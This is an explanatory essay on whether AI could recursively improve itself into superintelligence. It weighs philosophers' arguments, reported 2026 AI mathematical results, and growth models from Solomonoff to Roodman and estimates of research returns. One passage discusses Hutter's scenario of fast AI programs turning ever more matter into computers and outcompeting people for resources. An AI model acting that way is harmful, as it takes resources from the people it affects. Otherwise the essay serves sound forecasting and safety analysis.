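Suppose people build an AI that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If it is also 10% better at designing AI, it can build a successor that is another 10% more intelligent, and so on. The 49th machine in the series would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started it. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the series could continue forever without any machine becoming even 22% more intelligent than those people. The outcome depends on how quickly the returns diminish, and growth equations can make the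 condition exact.

The phrase "10% more intelligent" has no obvious meaning. Chalmers and Walsh point out that growth can look explosive on one scale and steady on another, such as a logarithmic scale. Chalmers therefore requires a scale that fits our ordinary judgements, so that we would recognise a system with a very high score as superintelligent.

He also offers a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with any ability that helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. If better programmers can create still better programmers, programming ability could explode, and any ability that rose with it would explode too. Scientific ability might rise this way, but wisdom or happiness might not. Still, a very good designer could perhaps create happy systems without being happy itself.

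Chalmers offers little direct evidence for proportionality. He suggests that a relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the gains will continue through many generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that greater intelligence leads to better design. I think Thorstad has the stronger argument.

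Thorstad also argues against a runaway on the grounds that research gets harder as it progresses. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. He argues that using machines as researchers would not solve this, because the problems themselves are harder, no matter who works on them.

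These figures are good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but they don't show that progress must slow down. As Thorstad acknowledges, they measure what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. Chip makers kept up the doubling for decades by spending more on research. If each generation of AI supplies enough extra research, progress could accelerate even though every discovery is harder than the last.

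He also argues that bottlenecks would limit acceleration. If nine tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. AI might write code almost instantly and still have to wait for mines, power stations and chip factories. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year, which might be enough to reach superintelligence even without runaway acceleration.

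Physical limits lead to a similar conclusion. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so they cannot keep shrinking for long. Walsh adds that some mathematical problems are beyond any computer, however fast. But both limits could be well above the human level, and a superintelligence would only need to be far better than people at the problems computers can solve.

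Thorstad also argues that more computing power adds surprisingly little intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. At least for games, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. In the Elo system for rating chess players, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

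Finally, Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis is so extraordinary that it needs extraordinary evidence, but some versions are more extraordinary than others. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in less than 18 months. Chalmers allows decades. A hundredfold increase over thirty years, for example, would take growth of about 17% a year. That rate would still be hard to sustain, but the claim needs much less evidence than Bostrom's model does.

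In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author similarly argue that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version with a model of when rapid growth would occur. When they shared the paper online, a reader doubted that running more copies of an AI is like hiring more researchers, since the copies all have the same ideas and training. One of the pair replied by imagining a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a laboratory that kept hiring would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with the same blind spots everywhere. The first few copies would surely be useful,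 but it is much less certain that the millionth would add anything.

### Speed and intelligence

Chalmers argues that even if the returns to intelligence diminish, machines could still become much faster, and that speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. If AI designed the chips it runs on and needed two years of its own working time to double their speed, each doubling would take half as much calendar time as the one before. In theory, speed would become infinite after four years, which is called a finite-time singularity. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but perhaps not before the machines were far faster than people.

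Walsh objects that a faster mind is not necessarily a more intelligent one. He adapts Vinge's example of a speeded-up dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter examines the difference between speed and intelligence more closely in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He is sympathetic to the idea of a singularity but thinks an explosion of speed might not look like an explosion of intelligence to anybody.

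Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world. If their computers speed up the programs and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no difference in their own lives. If they can see the real world, it appears to slow down and eventually stop. To people outside, the programs at first seem to think faster, then their affairs become too fast to follow, and finally their activity looks like noise. Hutter expects noise because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data.

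The effect on the people outside depends on how the computers grow. If the programs keep redesigning a fixed amount of hardware, people can watch from a safe distance. If they turn more and more matter into computers, people have to compete with them for resources and will probably lose, so an explosion could be dangerous even if nobody recognises it as intelligent.

Hutter gets a different result when the program speeds up but its surroundings do not. The program then has more time to think about each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions, but there may be a limit to what it can learn from so little information. In AI research, for example, a program that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the results of a large experiment.

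Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it does, since nobody can do better than a perfect strategy. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although finding it would take an impractical amount of computing. Hutter and a colleague had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, measured from zero to one, so on this scale it can never become infinite. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, scores highest. But people might be so far below the maximum that a rise towards it would still look like an explosion to them. Hutter suspects that they are, since people surpass dogs, and dogs surpass worms, in more than speed of thought, but he admits that he cannot rule out the alternative.

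### The "self" in self-improvement

Thorstad and Hutter discuss AI in general, but other critics start from how current systems work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He argues that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from training that rewards a model when a computer confirms that its answer is right. This makes models better at tasks with checkable answers, but not necessarily at everything else that improving themselves would require.

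Copies of a model also share the same training. If they set their own tasks and learn only from their own results, Salvaggio expects them to converge on the same few ideas. Something outside the models has to supply variety, and people do this today. If the "self" in self-improvement includes those people, then self-improvement already exists but is not autonomous. Nobody has shown that the process can continue without them.

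Chalmers's argument requires only that each system can create a more intelligent one, not that any system improves itself. The new system might have a completely different design. The outside signal can also come from experiments instead of people. An AI could train a small model in a new way, measure how well it performs and learn from the result. But someone or something still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what counts as better.

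Salvaggio's best evidence concerns this skill. In the summer of 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. If AI cannot tell when to start again, it is not ready to direct its own improvement. However, the study tested only particular models, so it cannot show that later ones will fail in the same way.

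### New concepts and the mathematics of autumn 2026

Klainerman, writing in October 2026, goes further and argues that AI's achievements do not show that it can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss function, a score that measures its errors. Klainerman asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. He thinks a system can find surprising things within the possibilities that people have set out for it, but that great scientific advances change those possibilities.

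Evolution shows that a simple objective can produce minds that invent concepts. It favoured animals that left more offspring and never selected directly for calculus, yet after a very long time it produced Newton, who developed it. This does not show that present training methods will produce such minds, or do so quickly.

He also compares autonomous self-improvement with the attempt to create life from simple chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the parts of a cell, but they cannot get the parts to sustain one another. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that a collection of capable components will run by itself. But a cell has to do everything at once to stay alive. An AI laboratory already runs with people doing the work, and it can hand over one job at a time, though the last few may be the hardest.

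Klainerman does not consider proving theorems the most creative part of mathematics. In the nineteenth century, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain why, and his theory transformed algebra. Klainerman expects AI to produce more results like Abel's, while people continue to develop theories like Galois's.

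In September 2026, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. In October, it released hundreds of results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Alpöge and Claude also proved a more general version, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called "vastly more important".

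These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out, but they do not yet settle Klainerman's narrower claim about concepts. Keating found many familiar ideas in the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance he thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the November proof was deep new theory and how much relied on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify it, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

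In March, before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao said he expected that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A proof that used a new type of mathematics would refute Klainerman, but one that made a new connection might not, because he already accepts that AI can combine existing techniques.

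The proof is also weaker evidence about self-improvement than about mathematics. Claude did not become more intelligent by finding it, which is the distinction Walsh draws. The task had a fixed goal and an answer that a computer could check, so it was the kind that Salvaggio expects AI to do well. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge spent about six weeks on the project and steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude developed the arguments and far surpassed him in the final stages. Alpöge's role in choosing approaches is close to what the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did badly.

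Still, some of the work of improving AI is very similar to proving theorems. Finding a faster algorithm is a mathematical problem with a checkable answer, and a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may be extremely good at it. *Understanding AI* suggests that such a proof could be an early sign of faster progress in AI, but also that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Designing better AI probably lies somewhere between mathematics and wedding planning, and nobody knows how much of it is like mathematics.

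The dispute therefore depends mainly on Chalmers's third premise, that superhuman AI would soon lead to superintelligence, and especially on proportionality. Walsh expects superhuman AI but rejects the runaway. Thorstad grants AI near the human level but doubts that the gains would last. Salvaggio's and Klainerman's objections mostly concern whether skill at solving set problems brings skill at designing better minds. It would be informative to know whether each generation of AI, when it helps to design the next, produces as large an improvement as the previous one did. Further proofs of famous theorems would be less informative and would not settle the question.

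## Growth equations that do and do not reach a singularity

Whether each generation of AI would improve the next by as much as before is a question about returns, and a short equation makes it exact. Let X be the amount of knowledge or the level of technology, and let X' be the amount it gains in a year. Then

X' = gX^φ

where g sets the initial speed and the exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 0, it doesn't help at all, and X gains the same amount every year. If φ is 1, twice as much knowledge produces new knowledge twice as fast. If φ is 2, it produces new knowledge four times as fast.

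Sandberg explains that the outcome depends on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1. Suppose that X starts at 1 and g is 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10% a year in every case:

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | No value |

With φ = 0.5, X grows forever, but its growth rate falls to 5% by year 20. With φ = 1, the rate stays at 10%, which is exponential growth. With φ = 2, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so X reaches a finite-time singularity in year 10.

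X becomes infinite at some date for any φ above 1, but the date depends heavily on the value of φ. From the same starting point, it is year 20 if φ is 1.5, year 100 if φ is 1.1, and year 1,000 if φ is 1.01. A forecaster who correctly judges that φ is above 1 could therefore still get the date wrong by centuries.

Some economists have rejected the equation because it reaches infinity. Sandberg describes an argument by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that only φ = 1 is plausible, because a higher φ makes knowledge infinite at some future date and a lower one means knowledge began from nothing at a definite date in the past. In the example with φ = 0.5, that date is 20 years before the start. Sandberg replies that a model can be useful without holding for all time. For example, a straight line describes a child's height quite well between the ages of four and ten, though it would greatly overestimate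 the person's height at sixty.

### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI research in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He imagined that engineers had built a machine about as good as a human scientist and could copy it cheaply. The machines would then join the people trying to improve computers.

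His model has two equations. In the first, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and it starts at 1. The community spends a fixed sum on AI every year, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. The community therefore grows at the rate

c' = Rx

where R measures the spending. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. If R is 0.1, it buys a tenth of that.

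In the second equation, the growth rate of x equals Ac, so a larger community improves computers faster. Solomonoff assumed that people alone doubled the computing power per dollar every four years, which gives A = 0.1733. Once machines had doubled the size of the community, computing power per dollar would double in two years.

Together, the two equations give

c' = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes this resemble the case of φ = 2, and c becomes infinite for any positive R. With R = 0.1, the community doubles in 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, and becomes infinite at about 11.0 years.

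Solomonoff printed slightly later dates of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01, which Sandberg repeats. Exact integration gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4. The errors are all a little over a tenth of a year, so he may have used an approximate numerical method, but they matter much less than his assumptions. Money has a limited effect in his model, since spending a hundred times as much shortens the wait by less than a factor of five.

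To estimate a date for the singularity, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending $10 million a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, so the model would reach infinity around 2036. This assumes that someone had also worked out how to program the machines. Solomonoff thought the necessary general theory of problem solving might take one to fifty years to develop.

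The weakest assumption in Solomonoff's model is that a community of a given size always doubles computing power in the same time. If the research needed for a doubling itself doubled every time, the model would produce only exponential growth. In the figures Thorstad cites for computer chips, the research needed per doubling rose much more slowly, about eighteenfold over roughly 21 doublings. At that rate, Solomonoff's equations would still reach infinity, although a physical limit on chips would prevent this.

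### Population and the doomsday equation

The most famous forecast of this kind is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a growth equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) reports that the best value of φ was about 2, which made the population infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. *Doomsday* argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster instead of merely competing for food. It predicted that crowding, not hunger, would kill our great-great-grandchildren.

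The population did not follow the curve that far. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

Writers disagree about when the forecast failed. Sandberg says the population has not fitted the curve since 1970, but IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell behind in about 1993, and Willms found it still ahead of schedule in 1994. They differ mostly because the population's growth rate fell below the curve's before its size did. On a curve with φ = 2, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until the singularity, so it should have been 1.5% in 1960, 3% in 1993 and 10% in 2016. Actual growth peaked at about 2% around 1970 and has since fallen to about 1%. But the population was already larger than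 the curve required when its growth began to slow, so the curve took more than two decades to catch up.

Kremer (1993) proposed a mechanism for the curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use each idea. For most of history, people were also poor enough that better technology increased the population instead of incomes. If technology's growth rate is proportional to the population, and technology limits the population, then the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which means φ = 2.

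Kremer found that this was roughly true for most of history, and the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) reports that the calculation holds up to 1950. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the curve is, because many explanations can fit a single rising line. But there are few such societies to compare.

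The mechanism failed because people stopped having more children as they became richer. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. This change broke the link between output and population, but it did not show that adding researchers leads to fewer ideas. AI might restore the link, since a company can turn money into more AI researchers much faster than a family can raise a scientist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes gains in AI efficiency as population growth for AI labour.

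### World output as a curve or a series of eras

Economic output avoids some of the problems with population, because it can keep growing when families shrink. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting in the year 0. The first doubling took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The series looks like a hyperbola only until 1975, because the doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years and the next took longer.

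In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) proposed that growth is exponential for long periods and occasionally jumps to a faster rate. He identified three eras from estimates of world output over two million years: output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years when they lived by farming, and would double every 6.3 years in a fully industrial economy. Each jump made growth more than a hundred times faster.

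Hanson's model of these eras fitted the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, which would have made output infinite in 2004. But the comparison favours his model because it has more adjustable parameters. When Hanson tested the model using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000. Output actually grew 37-fold, though a version that added four exponentials together predicted 35-fold.

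The figure of 6.3 years needs care because world output has never doubled that quickly. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years. He explained the gap as a slow transition from farming to industry, in which industrial growth would become dominant only in 2020. But the doubling that began in 2000 took 19 years, so growth had slowed when his explanation implied it should speed up.

Hanson calculated that if the next era followed the pattern of the earlier ones, output would double every one to two and a half weeks, and that this era might begin within a century. He admitted that this sounded fantastic, but pointed out that a similar forecast made before farming or industry would have sounded fantastic too. The pattern is a weak basis for such a precise number because it rests on very few transitions, one of them from the growth of animal brains to human hunting.

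The most careful version of the single curve comes from David Roodman's 2020 paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift all later history. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, his model gives φ = 1.55, a median date of 2047 for infinite output, and a chance of about one in 10^69 that output never explodes.

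Roodman rightly doesn't take that last number at face value. It assumes that the model is right, and his own checks found that it was not quite right. Growth was faster than predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower than predicted since 1960. Roodman points out in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* that slowdowns have ended before, but that does not mean this one will.

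The date also depends on which centuries a forecaster uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates φ at 1.5 to 1.75, close to Roodman's figure. Its extrapolations from the years 500 to 1000 reach infinity around 2100, but those from 1300 to 1950 reach it in the late twentieth century.

The choice between modeling growth as a curve and as a series of eras may matter less than it seems. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman argued that Hanson's eras also lead to a singularity if each is much shorter and faster than the last. Output might double in days in the next era, and in seconds in the one after that. But he also thought it quite possible that all the jumps between eras have already happened. Another participant suspected that growth before modern times was too messy for any neat equation to describe.

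### Kurzweil's curve and Modis's reply

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach a singularity in finite time. In the equations Sandberg sets out for it, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which alone would give exponential growth. Kurzweil also assumes that the resources for computing grow exponentially, so the growth rate keeps rising.

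Suppose X starts at 1, and its growth rate starts at 10% a year and rises by 10% a year. X is then about 5.6 after ten years, almost 600 after twenty and almost 200 million after thirty. This is double exponential growth. It would soon overwhelm any institution, but X is finite on every date.

Sandberg questions why computing resources should grow independently of knowledge and the economy. If more knowledge made the economy richer, and the added wealth paid for more computing, the same equations would reach infinity. Kurzweil considered such growth in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He thought it hard to justify any φ above 1, and he found infinite information too unlikely to accept. He also argued that doubling the number of internet users does not double the internet's value to each of them, which suggested weaker feedback.

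Moravec's calculations show that a small change in the growth equation can determine whether X becomes infinite. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of X, X follows the double exponential above. With the same starting values, X becomes infinite after 15.7 years if the rate rises with the square of the logarithm instead. No historical record is accurate enough to distinguish between these equations.

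Kurzweil's evidence included a chart of turning points in the history of life and technology. Theodore Modis had collected them from various sources and assumed that an event was more important if the next one followed it sooner. He found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up, so change would soon stop accelerating. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Modis attacked Kurzweil's method, the independence of the data and the assumption that progress accelerates in his reply.

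An S-curve looks exponential for much of its rise, so two people can read the same data very differently. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at first by about 10% a year towards a ceiling of 100. After twenty years it has reached 6.9, compared with 7.4 if there were no ceiling, so a forecaster with only rough measurements could not detect the ceiling. After fifty years the difference is obvious, at 60 with the ceiling and 148 without it.

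The turning points are less reliable than rough measurements because someone had to choose them. Sandberg warns that people know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, which makes history seem to speed up. The same problem affects other such lists, including the five "mindsteps" in human thought that Gerald Hawkins used to calculate a convergence in 2053. Modis was right to question the data, but his own S-curve depends on them as much as Kurzweil's curve does.

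### Economic models and tests

Economists usually ask whether growth could become explosive, which is a more modest question than whether output will become infinite. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

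In a model that Sandberg reviews, Hanson examined what would happen if machines could replace skilled workers. At first, computers are too expensive to replace people and only make them more productive, so wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough, they compete with people and wages fall. The number of workers can then grow as fast as factories can build computers, and the economy doubles in months. The model produces this growth without assuming that faster economic growth speeds up technology.

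The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave a reason to doubt that growth would take off so easily. In their model, the economy consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. *Efficiency vs Capability* summarises their 2019 result that fast progress in some tasks cannot sustain overall growth if essential tasks remain hard to automate.

The logic is the same as in Thorstad's bottlenecks, except that the slow tasks can also improve a little. Suppose that nine tenths of costs go on tasks where productivity doubles every year, and the rest on tasks where it rises by 2% a year. If the economy needs both kinds, with little room to substitute one for the other, output might grow by 82% in the first year. After ten years it would be twelve times as large, but growing by only about 2.5% a year, because the slow tasks would by then account for nearly all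 the cost.

A twelvefold increase in ten years would still be extraordinary, and the example assumes that the slow tasks stay slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that hard tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation spreads to them quickly enough. The outcome depends almost entirely on which tasks remain unautomated and for how long.

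In 2015, the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity. He reasoned that if information technology could readily replace other inputs, its growing abundance should eventually speed up growth across the whole economy. For instance, capital such as computers should earn a rising share of income, and productivity should grow faster. Kendiukhov reports that the tests generally suggested the singularity was not near.

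That was a reasonable reading of the data in 2015, but tests of this kind may give little warning. In Hanson's model, a new way of producing things can grow very fast for years while it is still too small to affect total output. In one of his illustrations, the new era begins slowly enough that in 2041 it raises the world's growth rate by only 6% of its previous value. By 2047, output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

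*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) offers newer evidence against an explosion. It compares two models of productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In the first, productivity rises by a constant percentage, and in the second by a constant amount, which corresponds to φ = 0. The second model fitted better across countries and periods, even when the analysis began by assuming that it was unlikely, and it gave more useful long-term forecasts.

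The newest mathematical work, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), models AI research done entirely by AI, with improvements arriving at random but more often as the AI gets better. In the model, an explosion is certain if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and impossible otherwise. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once. The randomness affects only when the explosion happens, giving a range of possible dates instead of a single one.

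They illustrate this with r = 1.39, which implies φ = 1.39. If the software initially doubles about every four and a half months, the version without randomness reaches infinity in less than 17 months. They stress that these figures are not forecasts. They also calculate how soon an observer could tell that progress was accelerating, assuming the observer sees every improvement and knows how often improvements arrived at first. If each improvement makes the AI 10% more capable, the observer would need to see about 29 of them, by which time the AI would be nearly sixteen times as capable.

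Put side by side, the exponents differ greatly:

| Quantity | Period or assumption | φ |
|---|---|---|
| World population, Von Foerster and colleagues | About two thousand years to 1958 | About 2 |
| World population, Kremer | A million years to 1960 | 2.2 |
| World output, Roodman | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 1.55 |
| AI software, Li and colleagues | Illustration with AI doing all the research | 1.39 |
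| Productivity, Jones and colleagues | Several countries and periods | 0 |

The estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Roodman points out that total output can accelerate even while productivity becomes harder to improve, if that output also pays for more people, machines and research. The weak productivity growth of recent decades was measured in economies where extra output no longer produces many extra people. It is weak evidence about an economy where extra output pays for extra researchers. The older population data are better evidence of that feedback, but they cover only human populations, and nobody has yet measured it in an economy run largely by AI.

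In Kendiukhov's model, AI improves exponentially while people design it, and hyperbolically once AI takes over the design. The early data look the same whether or not growth later becomes hyperbolic, so they cannot show which will happen. There would be a sign in advance only if the change were gradual, as progress began to rise above the exponential trend.

### What an infinity in a model means

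As with Kendiukhov's strong singularity, when a growth equation reaches infinity, it has stopped applying because something it leaves out has become important. Solomonoff said this about his own model, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

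Roodman suggests that his equation leaves out three things. It treats investment as continuous and its effects as immediate, which may be harmless when an economy grows by 1% a year but not when it grows by 1% an hour. It does not account for people changing how much they consume and invest as their circumstances change. And it omits the limited supply of useful energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

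Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents growth in their model from reaching infinity in finite time. If each round takes at least a month, for example, a year has at most twelve rounds, and a finite number of finite improvements is finite. But growth is still double exponential, so the difference from a true singularity would hardly matter to anyone living through it. With r = 1.39, the total number of doublings eventually rises by about 39% in each delay period.

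Forecasters also cannot tell from the infinity what kind of transition is coming. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity could use up, output accelerated as before, then fell to zero when the resources ran out. Actual population growth went through a gentler transition, beginning to slow about 55 years before the population equation's predicted date.

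## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI could speed up its own development without any new chips. If AI systems that do research made AI software more efficient, the same computers could run more of these systems, which would then improve the software further. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research since the field began.

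Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If this pattern continues, each doubling is faster than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. But if the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months and the one after that four and a half, so progress slows. The dividing line is four papers, where the work grows as fast as the workforce and each doubling takes two months.

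The general rule follows from the definition. If C is total research input so far, software efficiency grows as C^r. To double efficiency, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. By then, twice as many AI researchers are working on it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This number is below 1 only if r is above 1. The result matches the general growth equation, with total research as the growing quantity and r as the exponent φ.

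Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 times | The same | 0.79 times |
| Second doubling | 16.2 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Third doubling | 21.7 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| First five doublings together | 119 months | 60 months | 40 months |
| All doublings together | No limit | No limit | 58 months |

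With r = 1.5, the times (12 months, then 9.5, then 7.6 and so on) add up to a total that never exceeds about 58 months. Real software would reach physical limits first, and r would fall to zero as the software approached them.

Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took only a month, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

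### Estimates of r

Nobody has to wait for automated researchers to estimate r. It is enough to compare how fast software has improved with how fast human research on it has grown. The research institute Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software, using the number of researchers to measure research effort in its study of image recognition. Forethought collected the results and added a rough figure for algorithms in general:

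| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under given constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how little data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, and its range spans the threshold. The last figure is the typical improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, divided by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. It is the least reliable because most of those programmers and graduates never tried to improve the algorithms in question.

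None of these estimates is for large language models, the kind of AI that companies are using to automate research. A preliminary analysis by Epoch AI did suggest that r was at least as high for them as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson think the figures are too low, because better prompts and tools multiply the gains from better training and because measures of efficiency leave out abilities that earlier models lacked. They guess that each of these factors could as much as double r, and arrive at a value between 1 and 4. These adjustments rest more on judgement than on data, and they are large enough to decide the question.

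Newer work has not narrowed the range much. Naam writes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, with the software's current level held fixed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that they fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, since ideas get harder to find even in the toy model's explosive case.

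### Whether experiments need more computing power

Computers became much more powerful during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware. AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, so a laboratory that added a million automated researchers but no chips might leave most of them waiting to run experiments.

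One way to represent this is a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to study the question. Software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If a laboratory doubles both its labour and its computing power, progress doubles. If it doubles only its labour, progress rises by 46%. Doubling progress through labour alone would take about three and a half times as much labour. In a loop with a fixed supply of computing power, r would therefore have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, which is higher than the 1.4 for image recognition.

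This may be too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size, and the threshold returns to 1. But the extra experiments help little if researchers have to test new ideas on models as large as the latest ones, rather than on models the size of last year's.

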